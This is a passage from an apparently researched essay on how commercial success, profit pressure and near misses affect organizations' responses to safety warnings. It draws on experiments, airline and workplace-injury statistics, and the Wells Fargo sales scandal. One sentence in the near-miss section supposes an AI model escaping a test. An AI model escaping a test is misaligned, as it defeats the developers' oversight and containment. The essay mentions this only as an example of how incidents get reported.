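The larger gap is that the players made decisions about strategy and none about safety. They saw their results after every simulated year, and a telephone company that keeps the wrong prices loses customers, but weak testing may produce no bad result for years. If people persist with a failing strategy even when they can see the losses, they may persist longer with a dangerous practice that has not yet visibly harmed them, though this is only an inference.

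### When people rate luck as skill

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants gave similar ratings to the successful and lucky managers, and much lower ratings to the one who failed. An organization that judges its managers this way will promote some of them for luck, as Levinthal and March feared, and those managers will have no reason to reconsider the decisions that nearly caused failure.

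In a second set of experiments, people ran a simulated mission day by day and decided how much damage to a vehicle's wheels they would risk. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. In their account, a near miss makes a situation feel safer, and people act on that feeling even when the figures are the same.

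Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Sandman (2014), who advises organizations on how to communicate about risk, points out that safety professionals usually know how often a given kind of near miss turns into an accident, but other workers don't. For those workers, each near miss that ends well is evidence that such events are fairly harmless. Suppose a worker doesn't know how often skipping a certain check leads to an accident, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n skipped checks without an accident, the worker should put the chance of an accident next time at 1/(n+2). That chance falls from 50% at the start to about 8% after ten skips without an accident. A safety engineer who knows from long records that the true rate is 5% should still expect 5% after the same ten skips.

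Both of Dillon and Tinsley's groups had the failure data, so this kind of reasoning probably explains less of the difference between them. It would be a more plausible defense at an AI developer, which has no long records, though a few lucky escapes would still be weak evidence.

### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

The same group then studied natural hazards. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argued in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's perception of a risk. Their participants included professional risk experts and members of the public, and Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both groups took fewer precautions after a near miss.

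A year later, the three found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Some near misses seem to show that a system is resilient, as when a house stands through a storm, and others that it is vulnerable, as when the house nearly falls. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier 2015) quotes a summary saying that people who see near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions. People who see a disaster that almost happened do not become complacent in this way. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water.

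The researchers kept the danger the same but varied what people were told about earlier storms, to change how they interpreted them. One group might learn that the storms had passed without damage. Another would also learn something that brought the possible harm to mind, for example that a tree had crushed a neighbor's empty car. A third group would hear nothing about earlier storms. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, repeated the comparison and again found that people who had heard only of a harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves.

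According to Sandman, people who hear about a frightening near miss take roughly as many precautions as people who have no information about near misses. Stressing how close the disaster came therefore cancels the false reassurance, but it does not make people more careful than they were to begin with. Sandman makes an exception for very vivid events, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which the public took as a disaster even though very little radiation escaped.

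Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs. Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 experiment found that hearing about a harmless near miss did not change people's general willingness to take risks. It made them more optimistic, and that optimism accounted for their weaker precautions. Dillon's *Close encounters* suggests that a near miss changes how bad people imagine the consequences would be, but not their estimate of the probability. If that is right, repeating the odds to a complacent manager will achieve little, and describing the harm in detail should work better.

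Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, instead proposes that people neglect the general failure rate because they are absorbed in the details of the case. Participants prompted to think concretely gave higher ratings to a manager responsible for a near miss than participants prompted to think abstractly did. The two explanations imply different remedies, more detail about the harm for Dillon's and more distance from the case for Kirshner's, but an incident report could offer both.

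The person who describes a near miss has a lot of influence over what an organization learns from it. After a model escapes a test without harming anyone, an AI developer can report that its safeguards prevented harm or that only luck did. A company nearing a launch has an obvious reason to prefer the first description, and its staff may sincerely believe it.

### Experiments in which near misses made people careful

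Dillon or Tinsley took part in almost all the research that found complacency after near misses, so experiments by other groups are especially useful. Not all of those experiments produced results that agree with Dillon and Tinsley's.

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, paid 160 people to trade insurance against a spin of an 18-field roulette wheel. One field brought a large loss, and landing on either of its neighbors counted as a near miss. Near misses made no significant difference when people stated what the insurance was worth to them. But when they traded with one another in a market, buyers became slightly more cautious after a near miss, offering about 0.26 units more on an average bid of 2.2.

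Heinrich and colleagues note that the earlier experiments used hypothetical stories, while theirs used money. Roulette also leaves little to interpret, because everyone knows the odds and nobody can credit a robust design or a skillful manager for avoiding a loss. Heinrich and colleagues also describe a gambling experiment by Wu and colleagues (2017), in which people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just after it. Because such a small difference changed how people responded, it is hard to predict what they will learn from any particular near miss.

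A larger set of experiments also suggests that nearby disasters make people more cautious. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose a house on a map for each of 400 rounds. Two villages were exposed to disasters and one was safe. The screen always displayed the risks, and after a disaster it marked the damaged houses in black. The share of players who moved house in the next round rose by 8 to 14 percentage points if a disaster hit other houses in their village, and by 45 to 53 points if it hit their own. A disaster in another village had no clear effect.

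This fits the idea that people respond to a near miss when they can see the harm, since the black squares showed players what they had escaped. But players responded several times more weakly to near misses than to actual losses, and even actual losses had a limited effect. Of the 841 players, 261 suffered at least three disasters. Most of them moved after each one, and some chose the safe village, but they must have gone back to a dangerous one to be hit again. An organization that takes strong measures right after an accident could likewise return to risky practices, so its conduct a year later is better evidence of what it learned.

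Near misses seem most likely to make people complacent when nothing has visibly gone wrong and people can credit a sound system with preventing harm. These conditions are common in organizations whose products usually work. Together, the experiments do not support a general rule that near misses make people careless.

### From one person to a company

Most of these participants decided alone, in a session that probably lasted an hour or two. In a company, engineers, managers and lawyers may interpret the same event differently. Dillon says more research is needed on which interpretation would prevail if some members of a group had seen a reassuring near miss and others an alarming one. The answer may depend largely on who has the authority to stop a project, which the worried engineers at Morton Thiokol lacked on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

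Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, and colleagues studied NASA's records and found that the agency recognized more near misses when people stressed a project's significance and when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, according to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. This suggests that leaders can affect which events staff notice as warnings by giving safety more weight, but the finding is a correlation, and important projects may simply attract closer scrutiny. Tinsley has since written that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organizations miss the lessons of near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

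The main difficulty for the shielding claim is that neither line of research measured how commercial success affects responses to danger. Audia and colleagues varied commercial success but measured business strategy. The near-miss researchers measured responses to danger, but the success they varied was a safe outcome rather than revenue or profit. Applying these findings to the shielding claim requires assuming that superstitious learning carries over from sales to safety. That is plausible, particularly where the same executives review both, but these experiments did not test it.

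Researchers could directly test whether success slows responses to safety warnings by randomly assigning people to run profitable or unprofitable simulated companies, with profits determined by luck alone, and then giving everyone the same warning. They would record how long each player took to act and how much each spent, with equal safety budgets so that richer companies had no advantage. Half the players in each group would also have a rival close behind them, so that researchers could separate the effect of competitive pressure from that of success.

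## Statistics on profit, accidents and law-breaking

Researchers compare how often profitable and struggling firms have accidents or break the law, since they cannot randomly assign profits to real companies. Much of this research is on airlines because American carriers must disclose their finances and federal investigators record every accident. Profitable airlines had fewer accidents in some studies, but in another they changed their fleets less after a crash. Both findings can be true because a firm's overall safety is different from how it responds to a crash.

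### Profit margins and airline accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured commercial success by operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. An event counted as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, because a crash can reduce profit in the year it happens.

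Accidents come in small whole numbers, and the average airline in the sample had only 1.3 a year. Rose therefore used the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of rare events. If an airline expects μ accidents in a year, the chance of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

The expected number depends on how much the airline flies and how risky each flight is:

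μ = D · exp(a + b·m + …)

Here D is the number of departures in thousands, m is last year's margin, and Rose estimated a and b from the data. The dots stand for other influences on risk, such as average flight length, the airline's experience and the calendar year. The exponential keeps the accident rate above zero. A negative b means airlines with higher margins have fewer accidents.

Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) would have 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. An airline making 200,000 flights a year would expect 0.63 accidents rather than 0.68, and its chance of an accident-free year would rise from 50% to 53%. This difference is too small to notice in one airline's record, which helps explain why earlier researchers with less data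 had found little connection between profit and safety.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from about 14% fewer accidents to very slightly more. But the effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. That makes it harder to explain the link between profit and safety by saying that some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and avoiding crashes.

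Smaller carriers accounted for most of the effect. In comparisons of each airline with itself, a margin 7.6 points higher was associated with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines (under 75,000 departures a year), 13% fewer at medium-sized ones and 5% fewer at the largest. The figure for the largest airlines could easily be due to chance, and there were too few accidents to prove that the three groups differ. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) later used a longer run of years after deregulation and again found that less profitable airlines had worse safety records, especially the small regional ones.

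This is good evidence for the resources claim, but mainly for firms that are short of money. Even for those firms, Rose had no figures on safety spending, so her results would look much the same if the owners of nearly bankrupt airlines took more risks because their creditors would bear most of the loss.

Rose suggests that safety at large airlines may depend less on profit because they can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects them more closely. If easier access to money is the reason, a higher profit margin would probably make little difference to safety at an AI developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors. If inspection is the reason, we can learn little from the result about companies without a comparable inspector.

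### Why incident counts mislead

Rose repeated her analysis with incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. In the early 1980s, airlines had about 87 incidents per million departures, compared with three accidents, so incidents provide far more data. But the counts are less reliable, because accidents are hard to hide, while someone has to decide whether a close call was serious enough to report.

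The number of reported incidents is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that staff reported. Suppose a careful airline has 100 incidents and reports 90 of them, while a careless one has 200 and reports 60. A regulator who ranked the airlines by reported incidents would wrongly rate the careless one as safer.

Rose's data show signs of this problem. Foreign flights had about 35% more accidents than comparable domestic ones, yet airlines reported only 1% to 5% of the expected number of incidents on them, most likely because the FAA had little chance of finding out about an unreported incident abroad. In the mid-1980s, new software that automatically reported aircraft flying too close together seems to have increased the number of recorded near collisions, whether or not flying had become more dangerous. *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* reports that recorded near misses rose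 from 231 in 1972 to 840 in 1986, and warns that such figures depend heavily on the reporting system.

Reporting bias can favor either conclusion. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. If airlines in financial trouble hide some of their incidents, the true difference is greater. At the largest airlines, higher margins were associated with slightly more reported incidents. Prosperous large airlines may have reported more conscientiously, or they may have become more careless, as the shielding claim would suggest. Rose concluded that the data could not separate differences in reporting from differences in danger.

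Counts of the incidents that AI developers disclose have the same defect. A company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does little monitoring.

### Firms close to their targets

Peter Madsen suspected that earlier researchers had disagreed about airlines because they looked for a straight-line relationship between profit and accidents. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. He measured commercial success by comparing each airline's financial result with its goal, which depended on its recent past.

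Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit goal. According to his university, BYU, the risk fell by about 7% for every 10% an airline was above or below the goal. He found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

Below the goal, airlines with better results have more accidents, and above it they have fewer. A straight line fitted to such data will slope up or down depending on which group is larger in the sample, so studies using different samples can reach contradictory conclusions.

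This doesn't fully reconcile Madsen with Rose. Rose also compared each airline with itself, which comes close to measuring success against the recent past, and she linked bad years to more accidents. Madsen's airlines were safer in very bad years than in ordinary ones. Most of the years Rose studied were before deregulation, so changes in the industry may explain the difference.

Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. He doubts that managers consciously sacrifice safety to reach a target. This fits the pressure claim but not a simple version of the shielding claim, under which the airlines that had most exceeded their goals should have been among the more dangerous.

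Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found a similar pattern in other industries. The target in their study was a public one, the earnings per share that stock market analysts had forecast. Managers have good reason to care about it. eBay's share price fell by 22% when the company missed a quarterly forecast by one cent, according to Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

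Researchers examined more than 35,000 yearly injury reports from individual factories, warehouses and other workplaces at 868 firms. They separated firms that had beaten the earnings forecast by more than two cents from those that had met it or barely beaten it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Each year, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or barely beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, the trade site OHS Insider reported. The difference is about 12%, or between 5% and 15% after controlling for other characteristics of the firms.

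Injuries were more common where these firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. The link between targets and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Pressure alone may not explain the higher injury rate. A firm that misses its forecast by a cent has presumably felt as much pressure as one that beats it by a cent, but Caskey and Ozel put the two in different groups. Managers at the firms that just reached their targets may have cut spending and pushed staff the hardest. If so, the higher injury rate reflects what those managers did to reach the target, which not every firm under the same pressure does.

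Analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms with more analyst coverage had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Since listing on the stock market, Anthropic has been subject to both analysts' forecasts and their scrutiny.

### How airlines responded after a crash

The studies so far count accidents and injuries, which depend on equipment, skill and luck as well as on how managers respond to danger. Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, came closer to testing the shielding claim by studying the response. They examined accidents around the world that had damaged a passenger aircraft beyond repair, and whether airlines then sold off models that seemed less safe.

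Airlines with low profits responded this way more than airlines with high profits did, even though the response is expensive. An airline usually has to sell such aircraft at a discount and pay a premium for replacements, as Gaba and Greve explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, while those with high profits increased them by 29%. If both groups had been selling at the same rate before, the less profitable airlines would have ended up selling about 20% more aircraft than the others. Among airlines with poor safety records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell than those with high profits.

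This comparison is the right test of the shielding claim because the airlines had different profits but received a similar warning. The profitable airlines did respond, but less strongly. Gaba and Greve also compared airlines with similar safety records, so the difference is not simply because profitable airlines had fewer problems to correct.

Gaba and Greve attribute the result to concern about survival. When profits are low, safety becomes urgent because another accident or a scandal could put the company out of business, whereas a prosperous airline can expect to survive the same scandal. This differs from superstitious learning because the managers of a profitable airline may fully understand the danger but have less to fear from it.

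Profitable airlines are generally safer, and Gaba and Greve accept the earlier evidence that safety declines when margins are low, so they do not conclude that passengers should choose struggling airlines. Greve's explanation, in INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, is that different managers make the decisions about aircraft and about cutting costs. Top managers buy and sell aircraft, and they know what an accident could do to the company. Managers further down have to cut costs when profits fall, and may not realize that their savings affect safety. Top managers may even suspect this and replace aircraft partly to compensate.

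There are other possible reasons for the difference in sales. An airline that is losing money may want the cash from selling planes or need to shrink, and an accident gives it an occasion to sell. A profitable airline might instead improve training or maintenance, which would not show up in sales figures. That could even be the better response, since replacing a model does little good if the pilots were at fault. Less profitable airlines were also more willing to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst, so some were probably protecting their reputations as much as their passengers.

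In 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, Gaba and Greve predicted that few airlines would cancel their orders, because the model's biggest customers were profitable budget carriers. Southwest, the largest, had just completed its 46th profitable year in a row. But Southwest flew only 737s, and switching manufacturers would have been exceptionally expensive, so keeping its orders would have been weak evidence that its profits had made it complacent.

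### Ready cash and booming demand

Profit can affect safety through the money it provides. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tried to isolate this effect using 2002–2009 injury records from 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. Commercial success here means access to capital, which they judged by a company's debt, cash balance and cash flow.

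Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. Companies with more cash may therefore differ from others in some other way that makes them safer.

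To get around this problem, Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a tax law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007, credit became scarce, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due soon afterward. Rising oil prices enriched oil producers, some of which also owned workplaces in other industries. In all three cases, they compared the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

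Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that one standard deviation more cash flow would reduce a company's injury rate by roughly 8% to 12%. The oil comparison is the weakest because it covers only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies. But similar results from three unrelated events are hard to explain by coincidence, and together they are probably the best evidence for the resources claim.

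The injuries in these records mostly come from falls, overexertion and contact with objects. Companies with extra money can prevent many of them by replacing worn equipment or paying for training. It is less clear that extra money would prevent a rare disaster that managers do not believe will happen.

High demand also makes safety more expensive, because an hour spent on training or testing means more lost revenue. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied this in American metal mines, using the world prices of 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. No single mine can affect those prices, so a rise is commercial luck for the mine.

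Their model treats accidents, A, as depending on output q, safety training T and safety equipment E. More output leaves less time for training. If the price p rises, accidents change by

dA/dp = A_q·(dq/dp) + A_T·T′·(dq/dp) + A_E·(dE/dp)

where A_q, A_T and A_E are the effects on accidents of a little more output, training and equipment, and T′ is the change in training for each extra unit of output. The mine digs faster and trains less, and both add accidents. It can also afford better equipment, which prevents some. The theory alone cannot predict whether a higher price makes the mine safer or more dangerous.

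In practice, higher metal prices made mines more dangerous. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules rose by 0.13%. Violations that inspectors blamed on the employer's negligence or willful conduct rose by 0.05%. Government inspectors found the violations on routine visits, so the increase in violations does not depend on mines reporting their own faults.

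Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of extra cash from the effect of higher demand. Many companies own several mines that produce different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a copper mine and the price of gold rises, it has more cash to spend on the copper mine, but an hour of copper production is worth no more than before. In such cases, injuries fell at the mine whose metal had not risen in price. Extra cash seems to have improved safety and higher demand to have harmed it, and when both occurred together, the harm outweighed the benefit.

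This distinction matters for AI developers because their capital comes largely from investors. A funding round is like the money from the gold mine because it pays for safety work without making a delayed release more costly, while a surge in customers is like a rise in the price of what the mine itself produces. The comparison between a funding round and the gold mine's money fails if investors fund the company on the understanding that it will grow faster.

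### Whether unsafe firms go out of business

If the market-discipline claim is right, unsafe firms should be more likely to fail. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) tested this on more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years. The study counted an organization as successful if it stayed in operation, even under a new owner. It measured safety by disabling claims, in which an injured worker misses at least three days of work or is likely to have a permanent disability. Employers can't hide these injuries as easily as minor ones.

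Organizations with injury claims lasted up to 56% longer than those without, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. Most of the researchers had expected safe organizations to survive longer. Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, said in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail* (2019) that safety costs money and slows production, so organizations that neglect it gain an advantage. The data could not show whether this explained the difference in survival.

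Such a comparison can mislead because an organization that lasts longer has more time to record an injury. Statisticians call this immortal time bias. Aetion's *The perils of immortal time bias* (2019) illustrates it with a finding that Oscar winners lived about four years longer than less successful actors. The researchers had counted winners as winners from birth, even though an actor who died young had less chance to win.

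A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose injuries have no effect on survival, and every firm has a constant rate c of closing and a constant rate j of having its first injury. Firms that close without an injury last 1/(c+j) years on average. Firms that have an injury take the same average time to reach it and then last another 1/c years. The ratio of the two lifespans is

[1/(c+j) + 1/c] ÷ [1/(c+j)] = 2 + j/c

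If firms closed at a yearly rate of 10% and had injuries at a yearly rate of 5%, and injuries had no effect on survival, firms with an injury would last 16.7 years on average and the others 6.7. Even if injuries were extremely rare, firms with an injury would last twice as long as the others. The ratio would be smaller in a study that ended before many of the firms had closed, but a naive comparison could easily produce a gap of 56%.

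Researchers can correct for this bias by treating each firm as free of injuries until its first one, then comparing the closing rates of firms of the same age. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* cites work on methods for handling measures that change over time, and it analyzes the cost of claims by quarter. It also reports that organizations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. The bias would have made injured firms appear to last longer at every size, so it probably does not explain the whole result.

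Causation could also run the other way. A slowly failing firm usually cuts hours and staff before it closes, which leaves fewer people at work to get hurt. The researchers controlled for growth, staff turnover and output per worker, which should remove some of the problem but perhaps not all. The finding that Oregon's market did not reliably eliminate dangerous employers seems more secure than the exact figure of 56%, which deserves little trust.

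The advantage was greatest for large, old organizations, which could best afford to protect their workers. High claims costs were more likely to endanger young, small or fast-growing organizations. If the same held for AI developers, rapid growth would make them more vulnerable to accident costs, but only those they had to pay themselves.

Investors may still penalize unsafe firms without driving them out of business. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower company value. They could not rule out other explanations, but the loss is plausible because dangerous employers may have to pay higher wages and face more disruption. This gives some support to the claim that markets discipline unsafe public companies, though a penalty of that size might not change the behavior of a company whose value is doubling every year.

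### Law-breaking by successful manufacturers

Breaking the law is usually more deliberate than allowing an injury. In *Why "good" firms do bad things*, Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) studied illegal conduct by large American manufacturers in the S&P 500. Firms were more likely to break the law when they exceeded either their own aspiration level or outsiders' expectations. Exceeding outsiders' expectations had a stronger effect at prominent firms.

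Mishina and colleagues drew on two theories to explain why companies break the law more after success. The first is hubris, in which success convinces managers that they can get away with more, and it is close to the shielding claim. The second is loss aversion, in which managers who have done unusually well fear falling back and break the law to keep up their results. This is closer to the pressure claim, because past results become the target managers have to meet. Both theories predict the overall pattern, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

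Counts of corporate crimes also leave out those that nobody discovered. Regulators and journalists pay more attention to rich and famous companies, so prominent firms with excellent results may get caught more often even if they are no worse than others. Incident reporting has a similar problem, but it depends on what insiders report rather than what outsiders find.

These results could be reconciled with Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were lower at firms that had comfortably beaten their forecasts. Injuries rise when staff are rushing, and a firm well ahead of its forecast has less need to rush, but hubris does not depend on time pressure. A comfortable lead might therefore make a firm less likely to neglect safety day to day but more willing to break rules, although neither study examined both.

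### Comparing the results

| Study | Measure of success | Outcome | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Operating margin in the previous year | Fewer accidents at higher margins, mainly at smaller airlines | Resources |
| Madsen, reported by BYU | Distance from the airline's financial goal | Most accidents close to the goal | Pressure |
| Caskey and Ozel | Earnings compared with analysts' forecasts | Most injuries at firms that just met the forecast | Pressure |
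| Gaba and Greve | Profitability | Smaller increase in aircraft sales after a crash at profitable airlines | Shielding |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt and cash flow | More injuries with more debt or less cash; lower value at firms with more injuries | Resources, and to some extent market discipline |
| Charles and colleagues | Price of the mine's own metal; cash from sister mines | More injuries when the price rose; fewer when only cash rose | Resources for cash, but not for demand |
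| Pagell and colleagues | Survival | Longer survival for organizations with injury claims | Evidence against market discipline |
| Mishina and colleagues | Results above aspirations or expectations | More illegal conduct | Shielding or pressure |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three quantities as one. Suppose an airline aims for a 12% profit margin and earns it. Its level of profit is high, so Rose's results suggest that it will have relatively few accidents. But its distance from its target is zero, which Madsen's results suggest is the most dangerous position. Neither result indicates what the airline would do after a crash, which is what Gaba and Greve studied.

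Only one study has tested the shielding claim directly. It covered a single industry, and its measure of response could have other explanations. Evidence from airlines and other industries supports both the resources claim and the pressure claim, but most of it concerns total accidents or injuries rather than responses to warnings.

Suppose a profitable airline begins the year with 60 hazards, because it has newer aircraft and better training, and corrects 60% of them. A struggling airline begins with 100 and corrects 70%. The profitable airline is left with 24 hazards and the struggling one with 30, so the profitable airline is safer even though it is less responsive. Now suppose both switch to an unfamiliar kind of aircraft that brings each of them 100 new hazards. If they correct the same shares as before, the profitable airline leaves 40 of the new hazards uncorrected and the struggling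 one leaves 30, so the profitable airline is no longer safer. AI developers are closer to this second case. Each new model can bring hazards that nobody has met before, so past spending protects developers less and a slow response to warnings would do them more harm.

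## Companies where growth or profit delayed correction

Gaba and Greve counted the aircraft that airlines sold after a crash, but they could not find out what managers said when someone warned them. Investigators who can read a company's emails and question its executives sometimes can. At Wells Fargo, Boeing and Uber, people with the power to act received warnings while the company was growing fast or earning large profits, and they changed little until outsiders intervened. These companies are not a representative sample, because all three later suffered a scandal or a disaster. Alcoa, an aluminum producer, is a useful contrast because its chief executive put safety first without a disaster forcing him to.

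### The sales goals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, had decades of steady growth and profit. Its managers credited this to cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. They also believed that letting each division run itself had helped the bank come through the 2008 financial crisis in good shape. The leaders of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, raised sales goals year after year and ranked districts against one another. Some employees met the goals by opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

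Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by four of the bank's independent directors, traces the sales misconduct back to 2002. In an August 2004 memo, a manager in the internal investigations group wrote that cases of staff manipulating their sales figures had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Employees felt that they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had sharply reduced such cases by changing their incentives, and the manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its goals. The memo went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several others. The directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up, and Wells Fargo did not abolish the goals until 2016.

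Other warnings did reach senior executives. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, later brought charges against five former executives. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* quotes a complaint that an employee sent in 2010 to Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, and to the general counsel. The employee predicted that management would eventually set a number that forced staff to cheat, and added, "You have reached that point." By 2012, Tolstedt's own regional managers were telling her that the goals were too high. Reported allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and the number per employee nearly tripled.

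Regional managers also explained why the goals kept getting harder to meet honestly. Each year's goal was based on the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used. Suppose a region sells 1,000 accounts, of which 900 meet a real need, and its goal rises by 10% a year while real demand stays the same. To meet its goal, it would have to sell 200 unneeded accounts in the second year, 310 in the third and 431 in the fourth, when they would make up almost a third of its sales.

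John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, took comfort from a dismissal rate that should have worried him. In late 2013, after the Los Angeles Times had exposed abuses at local branches, he asked how many employees the bank dismissed for sales violations and was told about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's staff. He welcomed this as proof that 99% were behaving properly, but the figure covered only the people the bank had caught, and the bank was dismissing another 1% every year. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles city attorney sued, Stumpf wrote to a colleague that "right will win and we are right."

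The Wells Fargo directors concluded that Stumpf had relied on decades of success with cross-selling and on good results from surveys of customers and employees. The customer survey results were partly a product of the misconduct, because some employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach customers who might give a poor rating. One branch manager's scheme removed at least 192 numbers.

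Good results also protected Tolstedt. The bank's chief risk officer could try to persuade her but could not overrule her. When Lisa Stevens, a regional manager, talked to him about sales goals, Tolstedt told Stevens to stop. Stumpf praised Tolstedt to the board as the best banker in America. Two directors suggested in December 2015 that Stumpf dismiss her, but she stayed until July 2016.

Branch employees could miss their sales targets every month even while the bank did well every year. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Employees usually blamed pressure to sell when investigators asked why they had cheated, and seldom mentioned bonuses. The pressure claim explains why employees opened the false accounts, and the shielding claim helps explain why executives left the pressure in place for so long.

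The executives had little to gain from the false accounts themselves. Consultants calculated that removing every account and card the bank had identified as suspect would have lowered its cross-selling ratio, the average number of products per household, by no more than 0.04 from about 6. Tolstedt feared losing the honest business that the same pressure brought in. One witness recalled that Tolstedt was "scared to death" of ending an annual January sales drive in case it hurt the whole year's figures. The OCC likewise alleged that the sales goals had produced more legitimate sales than the bank could otherwise have made. It also alleged that unauthorized accounts had raised the share price by inflating the ratio, but that is harder to reconcile with a change of at most 0.04.

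Wells Fargo's directors had an interest in blaming management. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that they published their findings two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and calls such an inquiry only nominally independent. The directors wrote that managers had misinformed the board, and they judged their own mistakes fairly gently. But Stumpf himself told the OCC under oath that the misconduct had been a systemic problem since the early 2000s. Tolstedt never gave her side to either inquiry. She settled in 2023, consenting to a $17 million penalty and an order barring her from banking (OCC, 2023). Banking Dive reported that the OCC settled its last case, against her former risk officer, without a fine.

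Wells Fargo began correcting its sales practices before it faced any large penalty. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It began rising in 2013, when the bank first reduced its sales goals, and passed 95% by 2016. But the 2014 goals were still too high to meet, and the bank didn't abolish sales goals until September 2016, when it agreed to pay $185 million to settle with Los Angeles and two federal agencies. The board learned only from the settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people. Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned in October.

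### The cap on the bank's growth

Wells Fargo's revenue rose by 3% to $88.3 billion in 2016 (Fortune, 2017), so the settlement cost it about 0.2% of that year's revenue. More abuses came to light over the next year. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) says that the bank had put growth first without making sure that it was managing its main risks. The Federal Reserve also told each director that the board had not met its expectations, which was a harsher assessment than the directors' own.

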